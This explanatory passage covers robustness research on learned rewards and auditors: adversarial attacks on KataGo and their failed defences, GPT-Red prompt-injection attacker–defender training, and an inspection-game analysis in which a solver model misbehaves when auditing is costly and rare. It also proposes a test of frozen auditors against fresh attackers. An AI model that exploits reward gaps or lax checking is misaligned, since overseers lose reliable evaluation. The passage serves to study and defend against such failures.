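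Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-written examples of these "cyclic" positions to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then attacked each program again. In the table, search is the number of positions the defender examines for each move, and 64 is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level:

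| Defence | New adversary | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
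| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks took much less computation than the defences. The gift attack took 6% of the computation used to train its target, the separately trained adversary took less than 5%, and the last adversary of the series took 26%.

With moderate search, each new defender usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The adversaries likewise beat the older defenders, so the nine rounds did not cycle as the players of xy do. The final defender would have looked largely robust in tests against only these earlier adversaries, although new ones could still defeat it.

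The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against their own defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these adversaries had got stuck in training, because the ninth adversary beat every defender in the series. Without that later result, the three rounds would have been especially easy to mistake for a successful defence. Adv-RM's rule of stopping when the attack fails could lead to the same mistake.

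In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer argued that the separately trained adversary and the attack on the vision transformer were still cyclic attacks. Nine rounds therefore did not remove even one known kind of error. People who have learned to defend against one version can easily handle the others, but the networks didn't generalize this way.

A Go program should be easier to make robust than a reward for open-ended text. The rules give every game a correct label, and the program doesn't have to trade ordinary performance against robustness. The defences did make attacks require more computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger variety of attacks might work. Finding attacks was the bottleneck. Over the nine rounds, it took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

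Newer experiments with language models are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other on prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions that the defender should not follow. The defender's robustness on separate tests rose almost steadily during training, and it ended up most robust when the attacker was also learning. The defender therefore improved beyond the attacks used in training, but the results do not establish how much error a stronger attacker could find.

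*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested its defended models with attacks that adapt to each model. These attacks generally succeeded more often than a fixed set of harmful prompts, but less often than they did against models trained with other methods. The defended models' advantage over those other models was largest against attacks that write readable prompts, which the defence mainly targeted.

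### An equilibrium can be bad when checking costs something

In the games so far, checking outputs did not reduce the auditor's payoff. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a solver that may answer well or badly and an auditor whose payoff falls with every check. This game is no longer zero-sum, because the solver does not gain what the auditor loses by checking.

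Suppose the auditor earns 1 for catching a bad answer, pays 0.2 for every check, and loses another 0.5 if the answer turns out to be good. If the solver behaves well with probability p, a check earns the auditor on average

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 − 1.5p

This is zero at p = 0.8/1.5, so at the only equilibrium the solver behaves well just about 53% of the time. If it behaved well more often, the auditor would do best never to check, and the solver would then gain by misbehaving. If it behaved well less often, the auditor would always check, and a large enough punishment would make good behaviour the better choice.

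Heavier punishment does not make the solver behave well more often. The equilibrium rate of checking is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference in reward between an answer that passes and one that gets caught. With a gain of 0.5 and a difference of 2, the auditor checks 25% of answers. A heavier punishment that doubles the difference to 4 lowers the rate of checking to 12.5%, and the solver still behaves well 53% of the time. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch does help, but it would have to be 6.5 for the solver to behave well 90% of the time.

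This result is known in inspection games as the paradox of penalties. Laboratory experiments with people support it only in part. Inspectors check less when punishments are higher, but offenders respond to punishment more than the equilibrium predicts.

Learning does not settle at this equilibrium either. The solver's incentive to behave well depends only on how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's incentive to check depends only on how often the solver behaves well. Gradient steps therefore rotate around the equilibrium, as they do when the payoff is xy.

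### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the players' rewards during training to keep the solver behaving well without constant checks. In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter language model wrote Python programs or declined to answer. A second copy of the model, the auditor, tried to write a test exposing a bug. After each block of training, a controller measured the results on separate problems and chose the next set of rewards from eight options. Its scoring gave the most credit for correct programs, some credit for caught errors and declined problems, and a heavy penalty for undetected errors.

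The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With either of two fixed sets of rewards, or with the solver trained alone, it ended between about 60% and 62%. One of the fixed sets reproduced the problem the theory predicts, in which the auditor stops checking as correct programs become more common. At one point, the auditor wrote no test 99.7% of the time.

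Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed sets, but the solver solved fewer problems. It mostly declined problems it could not solve. When the researchers forced it to answer these, it failed on 99% of them, compared with 85% of all problems.

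It is less clear that the controller's choices caused the improvement. Over 80 blocks, it picked each option between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of the options' values were almost equal. Varying the rewards without choosing among them strategically might have worked as well. A comparison with a controller that chose at random would have tested this. The main comparison also used only one training run per method.

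The researchers suggest another remedy, which they did not test. A more reliable judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. An auditor that never flags anything would then still face penalties for the errors the judge finds. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers, each one it reviews must count 20 times in any estimate of overall quality.

### Testing a frozen auditor with fresh attackers

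Since neither theory nor a smooth training run shows how close the players are to equilibrium, developers need a separate test. A practical one is to freeze the auditor and measure how much error new attackers can find as their budgets grow:

1. Train several new attackers against the frozen auditor, with different starting models and methods and no access to the attackers from the original training.
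2. Repeat this with larger budgets, for example 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of the computation used to train the auditor, and continue past the budget planned for the final policy.
3. Label samples of each attacker's outputs with a source that played no part in training, such as hidden tests or careful human review.
4. Plot the largest gap found so far against the budget.

This curve estimates ε from below, so twice its height is the smallest regret bound consistent with the evidence. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final policy could probably find more errors with further training. A flat curve is more encouraging, but it may reflect weak attackers.

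The Go experiments illustrate both cases. Against the program from the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won over 60% of games at a search setting of 256 after 500 GPU-days. At a setting of 4,096, it stopped improving at a 4% win rate after about 1,400 GPU-days. Yet the last adversary of the series won 42% of games against the same program with 16 times as much search, so the first adversary's plateau did not show that the program was safe.

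Attackers can also be too specialized. In *GPT-Red*, attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at attacking it but did worse against others. Such attackers are useful for measuring the errors of one frozen auditor, but developers must repeat the test with new attacks after retraining the auditor, because reusing the old ones would mostly measure whether it has memorized them.

The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If 20 attackers all have a true gap of 0.10 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, the highest measurement averages about 0.16. Developers should therefore draw new samples from the attacker with the highest measurement and measure its gap again.

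Developers can run the same test on earlier versions of the auditor, because the last one isn't always the best. When Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, the auditor from about a quarter of the way through gave the best average results. Developers who choose a version this way need another set of attackers for the final estimate, since the first set influenced the choice.

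### Whether a small error is enough

A more basic objection is that no reward for a complex task can be free of exploits. Designers cannot foresee every way a policy could earn it, and people can label only a small share of what the policy might do. The policy gets a score for every output it tries, so more training lets it search further into unlabelled areas. Even an auditor with as much computing power as the attacker could not tell some good outputs from bad ones, as with outputs A and C, so the value of the game could stay high however long both players trained.

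The guarantee can hold even when the reward is imperfect. If the largest gap is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy that maximizes the reward loses at most 0.04. Many exploits can remain as long as the policies that developers might train cannot use them often enough to matter. A KL limit, a cap on training and a requirement to ask for help in unfamiliar situations all restrict those policies.

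This reply is convincing for tasks where an occasional bad output does little harm, but weaker where one failure can do great harm, because the gap is an average. If one response in 100,000 does 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary bad answer, it lowers the average true reward by only 0.01 times the damage of one ordinary bad answer. Developers would have to either count such damage at its full size, which makes a small gap much harder to achieve, or prevent it by other means, such as limiting what the system can access.

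The objection is strongest when optimization has no limit, but missing information is only one obstacle. Defended Go programs still lost to new adversaries, even though every game of Go has a correct result. A small measured gap for a learned reward therefore applies only to attackers about as strong as those tested, and developers should repeat the measurement before they train a policy with a larger budget or a stronger starting model.
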